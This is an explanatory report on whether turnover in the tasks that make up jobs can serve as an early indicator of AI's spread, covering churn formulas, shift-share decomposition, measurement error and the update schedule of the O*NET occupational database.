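# Task churn rates as an early indicator of AI diffusion

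## What task churn is and why it might reveal AI's spread

Task churn is turnover in the tasks that make up a job. Over a year or a decade, an occupation gains some tasks, loses others, and gives more or less weight to those that stay. Economists describe jobs in terms of tasks because a machine seldom does a person's whole job, and counting workers by job title misses the changes when a machine does only part of it. This approach has become a popular way to study AI's effect on work since late 2022, when chatbots made AI available to ordinary workers.

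Evidence of how fast AI is entering real work might help forecasters predict takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive tasks to doing nearly all of them. If task churn rises when AI enters an occupation, and rises before employment or output does, it could be an early sign of AI's spread. The open questions are whether researchers can measure churn quickly and cleanly enough for this, and whether the measure would improve forecasts of takeoff speed.

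### One job, taken apart

A computer programmer's job is a bundle of tasks, such as writing code, testing it and asking users what they need. Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's capability for performing tasks. Fixing a crash, for example, is a task that requires the skill of knowing a programming language. Much of the research on AI and jobs takes its lists of tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of about 1,000 occupations.

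Exposure is a rating of how far AI could do a task or speed it up, whether or not anyone uses AI for it. *Navigating the research on AI's impact on work* (Chanoi, 2026) describes three ways of scoring exposure, and programmers score high on all of them. The economist Michael Webb compared the wording of patents with O*NET's tasks and ranked programmers above 94 percent of the occupations in the sample. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans matched AI's capabilities to human abilities, which gave programmers a relative score of 1.272 and manicurists 0.034. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would at least halve the time it takes, and at least 90 percent of programming tasks met that test.

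Adoption is the actual use of a technology, and it can lag far behind what is feasible. In Autor's example, Nissan uses many robots to build cars in Japan and far fewer in India, where labour is cheap, although the robots would work equally well in both countries. Diffusion is the spread of adoption over time. For example, one programmer asks a chatbot to write a test, then the whole team does, and eventually most software firms use chatbots for tests and other tasks.

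The task churn rate is the share of an occupation's task content that employers and workers add, drop or reweight over a stated period. Suppose a programmer spends 50 percent of the week writing code, 30 percent testing it and 20 percent with users, and a year later the split is 30, 42 and 28. A fifth of the working week has moved to other tasks, though the job title and the number of programmers haven't changed. This is within-occupation change. Between-occupation change happens when the economy's mix of tasks shifts because some occupations grow and others shrink, as when firms hire fewer programmers and more nurses.

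*Lisa Simon on How AI Is Changing Work*, from the workforce data vendor Revelio Labs, puts the historical rate of task churn at about 4 percent a year, meaning that 4 percent of work activities across the economy would have to be reshuffled to get back to the previous year's mix. Over the latest three to six months in Revelio's data, the rate reached 8 percent, with 94 percent of the churn within occupations. Revelio links some of the rise to a decline in activities highly exposed to AI. The company published its own figures alongside the launch of a product that tracks them, and a doubling over a few months could reflect a change in work or in the data.

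A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the outcome a forecaster wants to predict. Task churn among programmers would be a leading indicator if their mix of tasks changed this year and their employment or pay changed two years later.

### The task-based view of technology

The standard account of how technology changes tasks comes from Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, as in bookkeeping arithmetic, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down. Their model of the economy has one equation:

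Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Output Q depends on routine labour R, computer capital C and nonroutine labour N, with β between 0 and 1. Because R and C are added together, computers are perfect substitutes for people in routine tasks, so routine wages fall as computing gets cheaper. Firms also buy more computing, which makes nonroutine work more productive because the bracketed sum of R and C multiplies N. Workers then move towards nonroutine work according to what they are relatively good at.

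To test this, the three economists joined official descriptions of job requirements to census and survey data on American workers from 1960 to 1998. Routine work declined from the 1970s and nonroutine analytic and interactive work grew, mostly in the industries that computerised fastest. In the 1960s, before most firms had computers, the same shifts were small and statistically insignificant. The task shifts could explain 60 percent of the estimated rise in relative demand for college-educated labour between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that contribution came from changes within occupations that kept the same name, and counting the workers in each occupation would not have detected those changes.

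"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" stated in 2003 that very few computer technologies solved novel problems or formed persuasive arguments. Language models now do both, so the paper's distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks no longer separates what computers can do from what they can't. Its mechanism for how computers change work holds up better, because it assumes only that machines are better at some tasks than at others and that one kind of task is an imperfect substitute for another.

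Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, distinguish a displacement effect, in which machines take tasks from workers, from a reinstatement effect, in which new tasks appear where people have the advantage. They attribute the slow growth of US employment over the preceding three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Autor argues that new tasks tend to go to people first, because people can improvise, and that machines take them over once someone has codified them. Checking AI-written code is a recent example of a new task, and it may not stay a human one for long. A churn rate combines both effects, so a high rate shows that work is changing but not whether workers are gaining or losing.

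*Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) presents a model in which a worker must perform every task in the bundle. When a machine takes over part of one task, the time spent on all the others grows in proportion. The programmer above followed this rule, because the ratio of time spent testing to time spent with users stayed at three to two as coding shrank. If AI took over coding entirely, the programmer would spend 60 percent of the time testing and 40 percent with users. This would hurt a programmer who was hired for coding talent and help a colleague who is good with users.

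### Weavers and machinists

A handloom weaver in 1802 worked one loom by hand, parting the lengthwise threads, sending the shuttle between them, beating the new thread into place, letting out yarn at one end and winding up cloth at the other. The first power looms did all of these tasks, as Bessen (2008) recounts in *More Machines or Better Machines?* Weavers kept the jobs that the machines did badly or could not do, such as replacing empty bobbins and mending broken threads. At first, a skilled weaver could tend two power looms. By 1902, an American weaver tended seven or eight and made over 25 times as much cloth in an hour as one had a century earlier.

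Freund and Mann reproduce a tally of weavers' duties from Bessen's *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?* (2011), which uses the records of a Massachusetts mill company. Handloom weavers performed 14 of the 17 duties listed, and the other three came in with the power loom. Power-loom weavers performed 11 duties around 1820, ten in 1833 and nine in 1883, two of those nine less often than before. This task churn continued for decades after the power loom arrived, and some of it required no new machine. In *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (2012), Bessen credits much of the growth in output per hour to better workers, who spent less of their time watching the looms.

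For Britain's handloom weavers, by contrast, the early change was in pay. In 1806 they earned about twice as much as cotton factory workers, and by 1820 they earned 25 percent less, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026). Yet their numbers did not fall until the 1830s. That late fall fits the case for churn, but a handloom weaver in 1820 was presumably doing much the same work as in 1800, for far less money. Whether the spread of the power loom would have shown up as task churn depends on how weavers were classified. If all weavers were counted as one occupation, it would be a change within that occupation. If handloom and power-loom weavers were counted separately, it would be a shift between two occupations whose own tasks hardly changed.

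Machinists' work changed in a similar way in the late twentieth century with computer numerical control (CNC), in which a program guides the cutting tool. Before CNC, operators positioned the metal by hand and chose and moved the tools themselves. With CNC, they set up, programmed and monitored the machine. In *How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity?*, Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw (2004) surveyed American valve makers about the years 1997 to 2002. Plants that bought new CNC machines were 27.5 percentage points more likely than others to report that programming skills had become more important for operators, and 18.5 points more likely to report that engineering knowledge had.

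On average, the same plants each gained one CNC operator and lost 14 other production workers. Plants that bought no new machines had no significant change in either group. So tasks and headcount changed within the same five years, and a survey that compares only 1997 with 2002 cannot show which changed first.

### Why tasks might change before headcount

The argument that tasks change before employment does is based on cost. A firm that dismisses programmers pays severance, loses people who know its systems, and pays again to recruit if it has misjudged the technology. Changing a programmer's duties takes only a conversation, so firms should do that first and cut staff later, if at all. Freund and Mann think history supports this, and that automation changes the tasks within jobs long before it eliminates the jobs. Their two main examples are weavers and machinists, but neither shows conclusively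 which change came first.

It is a hypothesis, and there are two good reasons to doubt it. One is that a firm can shrink by not replacing people who leave, which costs about as little as rewriting duties. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) gives suggestive evidence that hiring of younger workers has slowed in exposed occupations. If so, firms may already be reducing headcount this way, and task churn would not reveal AI's spread any earlier than headcount does.

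The other concerns how much of a job's bundle of tasks AI takes over at once. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which did nearly everything an operator did and sharply cut demand for operators, with a tool that files an academic's expenses, which frees time for other work and may even raise demand for academics. Churn gives an early warning only when, as with the academic, enough of the job remains for people to shift to other tasks. Programmers, with at least 90 percent of their tasks exposed, may be more like telephone operators, although a task that AI speeds up still needs someone to do it. Using data for 2010 to 2023, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* that demand for labour later fell in the tasks more exposed to AI. That fall would be expected whether or not the jobs themselves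 eventually disappear.

### From capability to recorded task change

Several things have to happen between an AI system's gaining an ability and a change in anyone's list of tasks.

| Link | In the programmer's case | Where evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model can write reliable software tests | Exposure scores, patents |
| Adoption | Programmers use it to write tests | Surveys of workers and firms, AI companies' usage records |
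| Reorganised work | Programmers write fewer tests and review more | Surveys of duties and working time, job postings |
| Recorded task change | A database drops, adds or re-rates a task | Successive editions of O*NET |

Job postings fit the third row imperfectly because they describe the worker an employer would like to hire. They may list tasks that workers don't do yet, or repeat last year's advertisement. The other sources also have gaps. Chanoi points out that usage records cover only people who chose one company's product, and that O*NET does not update every occupation each year.

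Each link can take a long time. Engineers at MIT built the first numerically controlled machine tool in the early 1950s, but for years hardly anyone outside the aircraft industry bought one (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022, *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*). The tools began to spread widely in the 1970s, after Japanese firms developed cheaper designs. According to research that Freund and Mann cite, the big shift in machinists' tasks shows up in job advertisements of the 1980s. About thirty years therefore passed between the capability and the recorded change in tasks. AI needs no new factory equipment and has spread much faster, but the links come in the same order.

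Task churn follows AI capability and adoption, so it could be an early indicator only of later changes in employment, pay and output. Adoption figures come sooner, but churn is still useful because those figures don't show how deeply AI has changed a firm's work. A firm whose programmers each ask a chatbot one question a week and a firm that has handed all its testing to AI both count as adopters, but only the second has changed how it works.

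### Churn without AI, and AI without churn

Many things besides AI change what people do at work. A new privacy law can add compliance checks to a programmer's week. In a recession, a firm may lay off its testers and have programmers test their own code. Ordinary software also changes tasks, as the figures for 1960 to 1998 show. Shifts between occupations are similarly hard to attribute to AI. When low-paid service employment in the United States fell after 2019, the economist David Deming told the Harvard Gazette, in *Is AI already shaking up labor market?* (2025), that AI was one possible explanation, along with higher wages, a tight job market and the pandemic.

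Comparison groups help with this. Boustan and colleagues compared industries whose types of machine tool computerised early with industries that used other types, and checked that the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. The more exposed industries then raised productivity and cut production jobs. An equivalent test for AI would check whether churn has risen more among programmers, who are more exposed to AI, than among manicurists. The test would still mislead if some other shock, such as a slump in technology spending, hit the exposed occupations hardest.

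The opposite error is harder to correct. AI can transform an occupation's output without changing its tasks. In the valve plants, the median time to set up a machine for the main product fell from three hours to one and a half between 1997 and 2002, but setting up the machine remained one of the operator's duties. Suppose that AI lets a programmer write code in half the time, and the employer then wants twice as much code. If testing and dealing with users speed up as well, the programmer's week still divides 50, 30 and 20, so measured churn is zero even though output has doubled.

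## How a rate of task change is calculated

A churn rate compares descriptions of the same job from two dates. The simplest description is a list of tasks, and a fuller one also gives each task's share of working time. Each type of description has its own formula, and the two formulas can give very different rates for the same change.

### Two formulas

List turnover depends only on which tasks appear:

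list turnover = 1 − (tasks on both lists ÷ tasks on either list)

Share-weighted change depends on how much time moves between tasks:

share-weighted change = ½ × Σ |new share − old share|

The sum covers every task on either list, and a task has a share of zero in a year when nobody does it. The formula halves the sum because every hour that moves from one task to another appears in it twice, once as a loss and once as a gain.

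Suppose that a programmer starts reviewing AI-written code and writes less by hand:

| Task | First year | Second year | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 40% | 30% | 10 |
| Testing | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Meeting users | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Writing documentation | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Reviewing AI-written code | 0% | 10% | 10 |

Four of the five tasks appear on both lists, so list turnover is 1 − 4/5, or 20 percent. The absolute changes add up to 20 points, and share-weighted change is half that, or 10 percent. The earlier programmer kept the same three tasks but moved a fifth of the week between them, so list turnover is zero and share-weighted change is 20 percent.

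List turnover is also known as the Jaccard distance. *Job Posting-Enriched Knowledge Graph for Skills-based Matching* (2021) uses it to compare the skills of different occupations and judge how feasible a move between them would be. Share-weighted change is also known as the index of dissimilarity. *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (Freeman, Ganguli and Handel, 2020) reports an index of 0.0775 between the US occupation mixes of 2005 and 2015, so about 8 percent of workers would have had to change occupation to restore the earlier mix. Revelio's figure of 4 percent a year appears to be of this kind. Some researchers omit the factor of one half from this formula. *Who Uses AI?* (2026), which compares the occupations represented in two waves of conversations with the chatbot Claude, reports the full sum, so its figures are twice what the formula above would give.

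List turnover also needs a rule for what belongs on the list. *An economic geography dataset of U.S. skill specialization, relatedness, and complexity* (2026) counts a skill as entering a county's specialities when an index of its local concentration rises above 1. A rise from 0.99 to 1.01 therefore counts as an entry, but a rise from 1.01 to 5 does not. For this reason, the dataset also includes a distance measure based on how often each skill appears.

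### Where task shares come from

No official source records how American workers divide their weeks between tasks, so researchers have to estimate the shares. The surveys behind O*NET ask workers whether a task is part of their job and, if so, how often they do it, on a seven-point scale that runs up to "hourly or more". Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, convert the answers into shares. They replace the seven points with 1, 4, 24, 104, 260, 780 and 2,080 times a year, where 260 means once every working day. Workers who never do the task count as zero. The average over all the workers surveyed is the expected number of times a year a worker does the task, and dividing it by the total for all the occupation's tasks gives the task's share.

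One of their examples is the farm labour contractor, who hires out crews to farms. Of the contractor's roughly 1,960 task occurrences a year, about 471 (24 percent) are supervising the crew and about 246 (12.6 percent) are recruiting and hiring.

These are shares of occurrences. A share of time also depends on how long each occurrence lasts:

time share = (frequency × duration) ÷ (sum of frequency × duration over all tasks)

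O*NET does not record how long tasks take, so Bouquet and Sheffi assume that doing any task in an occupation once takes the same amount of time. If recruiting took twice as long as the contractor's other tasks, its true share would be 22 percent. To test the assumption, they recalculated the shares as if nonroutine tasks took longer than routine ones. The original shares accounted for 86 percent of the variation in the adjusted shares when nonroutine tasks took twice as long, and 56 percent when they took five times as long.

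That is reassuring about which tasks are large and which are small, but less so about churn, because AI's most direct effect is on how long tasks take. Suppose a programmer writes tests every day and AI cuts the work from an hour to ten minutes. The programmer still answers "daily", so the estimated share of testing does not change. A churn rate based on frequencies would reflect AI's effect only if the programmer used the spare time to do other tasks more often, or dropped some tasks altogether.

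Tasks can be weighted in other ways, and the choice affects the results. O*NET rates each task's importance and relevance, and some researchers count an occupation's core tasks twice as heavily as its supplemental ones. Bouquet and Sheffi found that their own shares were only moderately correlated with any of these weights. Other things equal, workers in occupations concentrated on a few tasks earned more when concentration was measured with these shares, but less when it was measured with importance ratings. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, a study of American job postings, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) use a similar two-to-one rule, giving double weight to tasks that need specialised skills. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) ask workers directly which tasks they regularly do. The share of workers who do each task is stable from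 one survey wave to the next, which suggests that the method produces little false change.

Whatever their source, the weights make a large difference because tasks take up very unequal shares of an occupation's work. Bouquet and Sheffi's shares run from below 0.1 percent to 27 percent, and an average occupation's top three tasks take up 31 percent of its work. The median occupation has 19 tasks. If it drops one, list turnover is 1/19, or about 5 percent, whichever task it was, but share-weighted change could be anything from under 0.1 percent to 27 percent. Share-weighted change is the better measure of how much work AI has changed, if the shares are reliable. List turnover is better for tracking new tasks, which start with small shares.

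### Within, between and interaction

Economists separate within-occupation from between-occupation change with a shift-share decomposition. Take any feature of work that has an average across the economy, such as exposure to AI. If w is an occupation's share of all workers and a is its exposure, the average is

A = Σ w × a

with the sum running over occupations. By the second date, w has become w + Δw and a has become a + Δa. Multiplying out gives

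(w + Δw)(a + Δa) = wa + wΔa + aΔw + ΔwΔa

Subtracting the original wa and adding up over occupations leaves the change in the average:

ΔA = Σ wΔa + Σ aΔw + Σ ΔwΔa

The first sum is the within-occupation part, which holds the mix of occupations fixed while their exposure changes. The second is the between-occupation part, which holds each occupation's exposure fixed while workers move between occupations. The last is the interaction, which arises when an occupation's size and exposure change together. Freeman and colleagues applied this formula to O*NET data and found that most change was within occupations.

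Suppose that there are two occupations of equal size, with exposures of 0.6 and 0.2, so the average is 0.4. The first then shrinks to 40 percent of workers and its exposure falls to 0.5, while the second grows to 60 percent and is otherwise unchanged. The new average is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32, a fall of 0.08. The parts are:

- within: 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05
- between: 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.1 = −0.04
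- interaction: (−0.1) × (−0.1) = +0.01

The interaction is positive because the within part is calculated as if half of all workers saw their exposure fall, but only 40 percent were still in that occupation by the end.

Using the first date as the base is a convention. The second date would do as well, and so would the average of the two, which leaves no interaction. The same example then gives different answers:

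| Base | Within | Between | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First date | −0.05 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| Second date | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Average of the two | −0.045 | −0.035 | none |

The within part is five-eighths of the fall in the first row and half of it in the second. Wang and colleagues use 2021, before ChatGPT, as their base and report the interaction separately. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which extracts tasks from 752.6 million Chinese job ads, uses the average. Readers need to allow for this difference in method before interpreting the gap between the American and Chinese results.

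As with the weavers, the split depends on how finely the researcher divides occupations. Say half of the first occupation's workers were juniors with an exposure of 0.7 and half were seniors with 0.5, and the occupation lost all its juniors. Its exposure would fall from 0.6 to 0.5 without any change in what a senior does. Wang and colleagues avoid this by separating jobs by seniority as well as by industry. They leave out categories that exist at only one of the two dates, because these have no change in exposure to measure, and rescale the rest. An entirely new kind of job therefore doesn't affect the result.

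A change in average exposure can't serve as a churn rate, because a programmer could swap every task for an equally exposed one without changing the average. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the same algebra to each task type's share of all advertised work. Even then, changes in different occupations can cancel out. If programmers shift a tenth of their time from coding to documentation while an equal number of technical writers do the reverse, each occupation has 10 percent churn, but the economy as a whole has none. An economy-wide figure such as Revelio's can therefore be well below the churn in a typical job.

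### How errors create churn

If an occupation's tasks stay the same between two surveys, but each survey misses 5 percent of them at random, a task appears on both lists with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 and on at least one with probability 1 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.9975. The ratio of the first probability to the second is about 0.905, so measured list turnover is about 9.5 percent even though no tasks changed. For any miss rate m, false turnover is 2m/(1 + m), nearly double the miss rate when m is small.

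This error is the same size whether the surveys are a month or ten years apart. An analyst who compared lists every month and added up the results would report false churn of about 114 percent a year. Real change usually accumulates, so measuring turnover over gaps of one, two and five years helps to separate it from the error. The part that doesn't grow with the gap is probably error.

Weighting by shares doesn't remove the problem, because the formula ignores the direction of each change and random errors add up instead of cancelling. Bouquet and Sheffi publish standard errors for the farm labour contractor's seven tasks, ranging from 1.5 to 7.3 percentage points. Suppose O*NET surveyed the same unchanged occupation twice, with separate samples and normally distributed errors of that size. The expected gap between two estimates for a task is about 1.13 times its standard error. Adding up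 the seven gaps and halving the total gives a false share-weighted change of about 17 percent. Larger samples would reduce this error, but O*NET usually surveys only 20 to 40 workers per occupation, according to Freeman and colleagues. The shift-share parts are less vulnerable because they keep their plus and minus signs, so errors in different occupations tend to offset each other.

Churn is still usable as an indicator if its error rate is constant. If false turnover is always 9.5 percent, a rise in measured churn to 15 percent reflects real change. Chen and colleagues call a changing error rate a first-order threat to comparisons over time. The rate could change, for instance, if a data company starts using a better model to read job ads. To check for this, they track the share of ads in which their method finds no task, which was 7.1 percent in late 2023 and 7.5 percent in early 2026.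 The similar figures suggest that the error rate has been stable, but this check doesn't detect tasks missed in ads where the method finds at least one.

### What counts as one task

O*NET alone offers several levels of detail. Version 30.3 has 19,281 task statements, 2,087 detailed work activities and 332 broader activities, according to Chen and colleagues. Dividing work into finer tasks can only raise share-weighted change or leave it the same. If a programmer moves a tenth of the week from writing Java to writing Python, churn is 10 percent if these count as two tasks and zero if both count as "writing code". Chen and colleagues have 44,479 tasks but run their decomposition on 697 broad types, so it misses any churn among tasks within a type.

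The level of detail at which skills are compared can reverse a ranking of occupations by how much they changed. Tong, Wu and Evans (2021), in *Low-Skilled Occupations Face the Highest Upskilling Pressure*, first added up the changes in how often job ads ask for each skill, a method they take from David Deming and Kadeem Noray. By that measure, programmers' skills changed 175 percent more than those of food batchmakers, who operate mixing and cooking equipment. The ranking reversed when the researchers counted a switch between similar skills as a small change, and also when they grouped similar skills into clusters. Tong and colleagues are interested in the cost of retraining, so it makes sense for them to discount a programmer's move to another language. Anyone measuring AI's spread should be slower to discount such moves, since a switch from one coding tool to another may be the change they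 need to detect.

Synonyms can also create false churn. Chen and colleagues found 797 ways of writing "maintain client relationships". If a method fails to merge two of them, an employer who only rewords an ad appears to drop one task and add another. On a list of 20 tasks, that is a turnover of 2/21, or 9.5 percent, the same as from missing 5 percent of tasks. Merging too many phrases hides real changes, since "equipment maintenance" and "client maintenance" share a word but are different tasks. Chen and colleagues had a language model judge about 520,000 pairs of phrases and told it to keep uncertain pairs separate. This preserves real differences but leaves some false churn when wording changes.

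The way survey answers are summarized can also change whether a measure rises or falls. Freeman and colleagues measured the share of workers who gave one of the top two answers, on a five-point scale, to a question about how unstructured their work was. That share fell slightly between 2005 and 2015, but the average answer, which they used in an online appendix, rose slightly.

### Fixed lists and new tasks

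A fixed list cannot register a new task because the method can only match what it finds to existing entries. The tasks that AI creates are the most likely to be missed in this way. In the programmer example, the list might predate the task of reviewing AI-written code. If the method discards what it can't match, only the four old tasks remain, and their shares rescale to 33, 33, 22 and 11 percent. List turnover then falls from 20 percent to zero, and share-weighted change falls from 10 percent to 6.7 percent. If the method instead files the new task under the nearest old one, "writing code", that entry stays at 40 percent and both measures are zero.

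Updating the task list captures new tasks but can misdate them, because a task that spread over five years appears all at once in the year of the revision. Researchers using job ads can correct this by applying the new list to old ads. Chen and colleagues can rescan their whole archive in hours, and they keep each version of the list so that others can reproduce earlier results. They also track the share of newly extracted phrases that match nothing on the list, because a sustained rise would suggest that employers are describing new work. Surveys can't be corrected this way, because nobody can go back and ask the workers of 2015 about a task added to the questionnaire in 2025. Bouquet and Sheffi warn that O*NET updates its lists late and may understate emerging tasks. Their own shares come from a single release, and they leave comparing several releases to later work.

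The last choice is which dates to compare. Suppose a programmer's coding share goes from 50 percent to 30 and back to 50 over three years, with testing making up the difference. Comparing the third year with the first shows no churn, while comparing each year with the one before shows 20 percent churn twice. Year-on-year comparison is better for catching a sudden change, and comparison with the first year is better for showing whether the change lasted. Monthly data should be compared with the same month in an earlier year, so that seasonal work, such as an accountant's tax season, isn't mistaken for a change in the job.

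## Revisions to O*NET, the US occupational database

O*NET is an obvious place to look for task churn because it covers almost every American occupation, has published workers' ratings since 2003, and lets anyone download and compare its old releases. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 leading studies of AI's impact on work, 16 of which used O*NET data. But two releases can differ for reasons that have nothing to do with work. O*NET may have surveyed an occupation in between, or it may have changed its rules for what belongs on a list.

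### How a task enters and leaves the list

O*NET's contractor, RTI International, gathers most of the data from workers. It samples businesses that are likely to employ people in a given occupation, and a contact at each business hands questionnaires to randomly chosen employees (Department of Labor, *Supporting Statement Part A*, 2024). This method has covered about three-quarters of occupations. For the rest, where workers are scarce or hard to reach, RTI surveys experts such as trainers, supervisors and experienced workers. It finds them mainly through professional associations.

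A task stays on the occupation's list if at least 25 percent of respondents consider it relevant. Respondents can also write in missing tasks. Analysts look for tasks that several people have suggested and draft statements describing them, which O*NET publishes in a separate file of "emerging tasks". The next time O*NET surveys the occupation, respondents rate the new statements, which must pass the same 25 percent test (Lewis, Gregory and Morris, 2025, *Adding Drone-Specific Tasks to the O*NET Database*). A new task therefore normally needs two surveys of the same occupation, one for workers to suggest it and another to confirm it, while an old task can drop off after one. Analysts sometimes write tasks from internet research instead, which O*NET considers quicker and cheaper than asking workers.

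Many entries in O*NET's file of emerging tasks describe old work. Release 30.2, from February 2026, lists taking x-rays as an emerging task for chiropractors, opening and closing the library for library technicians, and presenting research at seminars for economists. These entries fill gaps in the database, so counting them as churn would be a mistake. Another entry, for computer systems analysts, is writing code. It is dated August 2023, when chatbots could already do some of that work.

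Entries can also stay in the file for years. Designing wind turbine components, an emerging task for wind energy engineers, was still there in 2026 with a date of July 2012. An older edition of O*NET's *Emerging Tasks*, the page that documents the file, reports that in 2020 six film projectionists suggested a task of downloading the digital keys that unlock films. The task was new, but projectionists are among a handful of occupations that O*NET no longer plans to survey, according to a footnote in its *Office of Management and Budget Clearance*, so no worker is due to confirm it.

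More than three years after ChatGPT's release, the file barely covered generative AI. In release 30.2, none of the emerging tasks for managers or for business, computing, engineering, science, legal, teaching and media occupations mentions AI or chatbots, while thirty concern drones. One likely reason is the slow survey schedule. Another is that people tend to describe what they do without naming the tool, so an economist who drafts a report with a chatbot would still write "prepare reports".

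In February 2025, O*NET revised the way it handles suggestions for emerging tasks. *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which language-processing software does some of the review, so that analysts can get through more suggestions and produce more tasks. *Streamlining the Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System* (Dahlke and Putka, 2021) describes an earlier version. The revision makes the length of the emerging tasks file hard to interpret, because a more productive process would lengthen the file even if work had stopped changing. The file had 258 entries in release 25.2, 218 in release 28.2, 328 in release 30.3 and 338 in release 31.0 (the last figure is from the *hasEmergingTask* page of O*NET's data dictionary). Outsiders also can't judge how strong the evidence for an entry is. The file used to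 give the number of workers who had suggested each task, which was ten in one of O*NET's examples and six in another, but O*NET removed that column in release 29.0.

### Drone tasks drafted with ChatGPT

The drone entries came from a pilot project in which Lewis and colleagues tried to avoid waiting for workers' suggestions. O*NET already listed job titles such as "Drone Operator", but it had no task statements about using drones. The researchers gave GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, a description of each of the 923 occupations for which O*NET collects data, and asked for new tasks missing from the current list. The resulting 9,366 suggestions covered all kinds of topics and cost less than $40.

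The researchers kept the 103 suggestions that concerned drones. Two analysts rejected 41 of these, for example because they duplicated an existing task or because workers in the occupation were unlikely to do them. Twelve drone specialists from a college training programme run by the Federal Aviation Administration then reviewed the other 62 and judged 56 already relevant. The researchers dropped four of the 62 and postponed three, and O*NET published the remaining 55 statements in May 2025. Two were revisions of existing tasks and the rest were new.

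The pilot shows that O*NET can add tasks cheaply without waiting for a survey. It shows much less about how many people use drones at work, because the reviewers were drone experts, and people who teach drone operation may overestimate where drones are useful. Surveyors and photographers will not rate the statements until O*NET next surveys their occupations. The 9,366 suggestions also don't measure how many tasks are missing from the lists, because the script in the report's appendix replaces the task list at each step instead of extending it. GPT-4 may therefore have been given only the last task in each occupation and repeated many of the others.

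The shared date of May 2025 also makes it look as if 55 occupations took up drones in the same month. Lewis and colleagues suggest using the method for other emerging technologies. If O*NET uses it for AI, AI tasks will appear in dozens of occupations at once, and the date of the jump will only reflect when O*NET did the project.

### The real refresh rate

O*NET reports that it updated all 923 occupations in each year from 2022 to 2025, counting an occupation as updated if any information about it changed. The new information can come from any of twelve sources, including job postings, machine learning and web research. Release 30.1, in December 2025, updated 923 occupations, largely with new lists of related occupations and new ratings of work styles, but revised the task list of only one.

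New task ratings come once a year, normally in August, and cover far fewer occupations. O*NET's release notes, *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, give the counts up to release 30.0, and O*NET gives those for release 31.0, the latest. The last column covers detailed work activities, the standardised activities that analysts link to each occupation's tasks.

| Release | Date | Occupations with new task ratings | Occupations with new or revised activity links |
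|---|---|---|---|
| 25.0 | August 2020 | 100 | 79 |
| 26.0 | August 2021 | 100 | 238 |
| 27.0 | August 2022 | 80 | 12 |
| 28.0 | August 2023 | 90 | 65 |
| 29.0 | August 2024 | 80 | 42 |
| 30.0 | August 2025 | 78 | 170 |
| 31.0 | August 2026 | 205 | 205 |

From release 25.0 to release 30.0, O*NET updated the task ratings of 88 occupations a year on average. At that pace, updating all 923 occupations would take 10.5 years. Release 31.0 updated 205 occupations, more than double the earlier average. Including it raises the average to 105 a year, which would shorten a full update to just under nine years. At 205 a year, a full update would take four and a half years.

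O*NET made 2,561 updates from April 2003 to August 2024, or about 120 a year, which implies a cycle of nearly eight years. The five-year cycle often attributed to it would require updating about 185 occupations a year. O*NET met that pace from 2004 to 2006, when it published two batches of about 100 every year, but it never exceeded 126 a year from 2007 to 2025. Release 31.0 returns to the early pace, but one release is too little evidence that the pace will last.

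These figures determine how long O*NET takes to add a new task. If O*NET surveys each occupation every T years, workers who start doing a new task at a random moment wait T/2 years on average before they can suggest it, and another T years before they can confirm it. The total is almost 16 years at the pace of 2020 to 2025, and about seven at the pace of release 31.0. A task that workers stop doing stays on the list for only T/2 years on average, or about five years at the slower pace. O*NET would therefore tend to record the loss of tasks to AI long before it recorded new tasks created by AI.

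### What the schedule does to a churn rate

Suppose that tasks change at a steady rate of c a year and that O*NET surveys occupations in strict rotation. Each year it surveys 1/T of them and picks up the change of the past T years, so the database as a whole changes by c, which is the right answer. Now suppose that AI doubles the rate of change. An occupation surveyed k years later has had T − k years of change at the old rate and k years at the new one, so

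measured churn = (1/T) × [(T − k)c + 2kc] = c(1 + k/T)

With T at 10.5 years, measured churn is only 10 percent higher after one year and 19 percent higher after two, and it takes the full 10.5 years to double. A forecaster would find it hard to tell such a gradual rise from survey error.

A faster pace of surveying can make churn appear to rise when it hasn't. Between releases 30.0 and 31.0, the number of occupations with new task ratings went from 78 to 205. Dividing the number of changed tasks by the number of tasks in the whole database would put churn at about 2.6 times its previous level, even if the typical occupation had changed no more than before. AI was spreading quickly in the same twelve months, so the apparent increase would be easy to mistake for an effect of AI.

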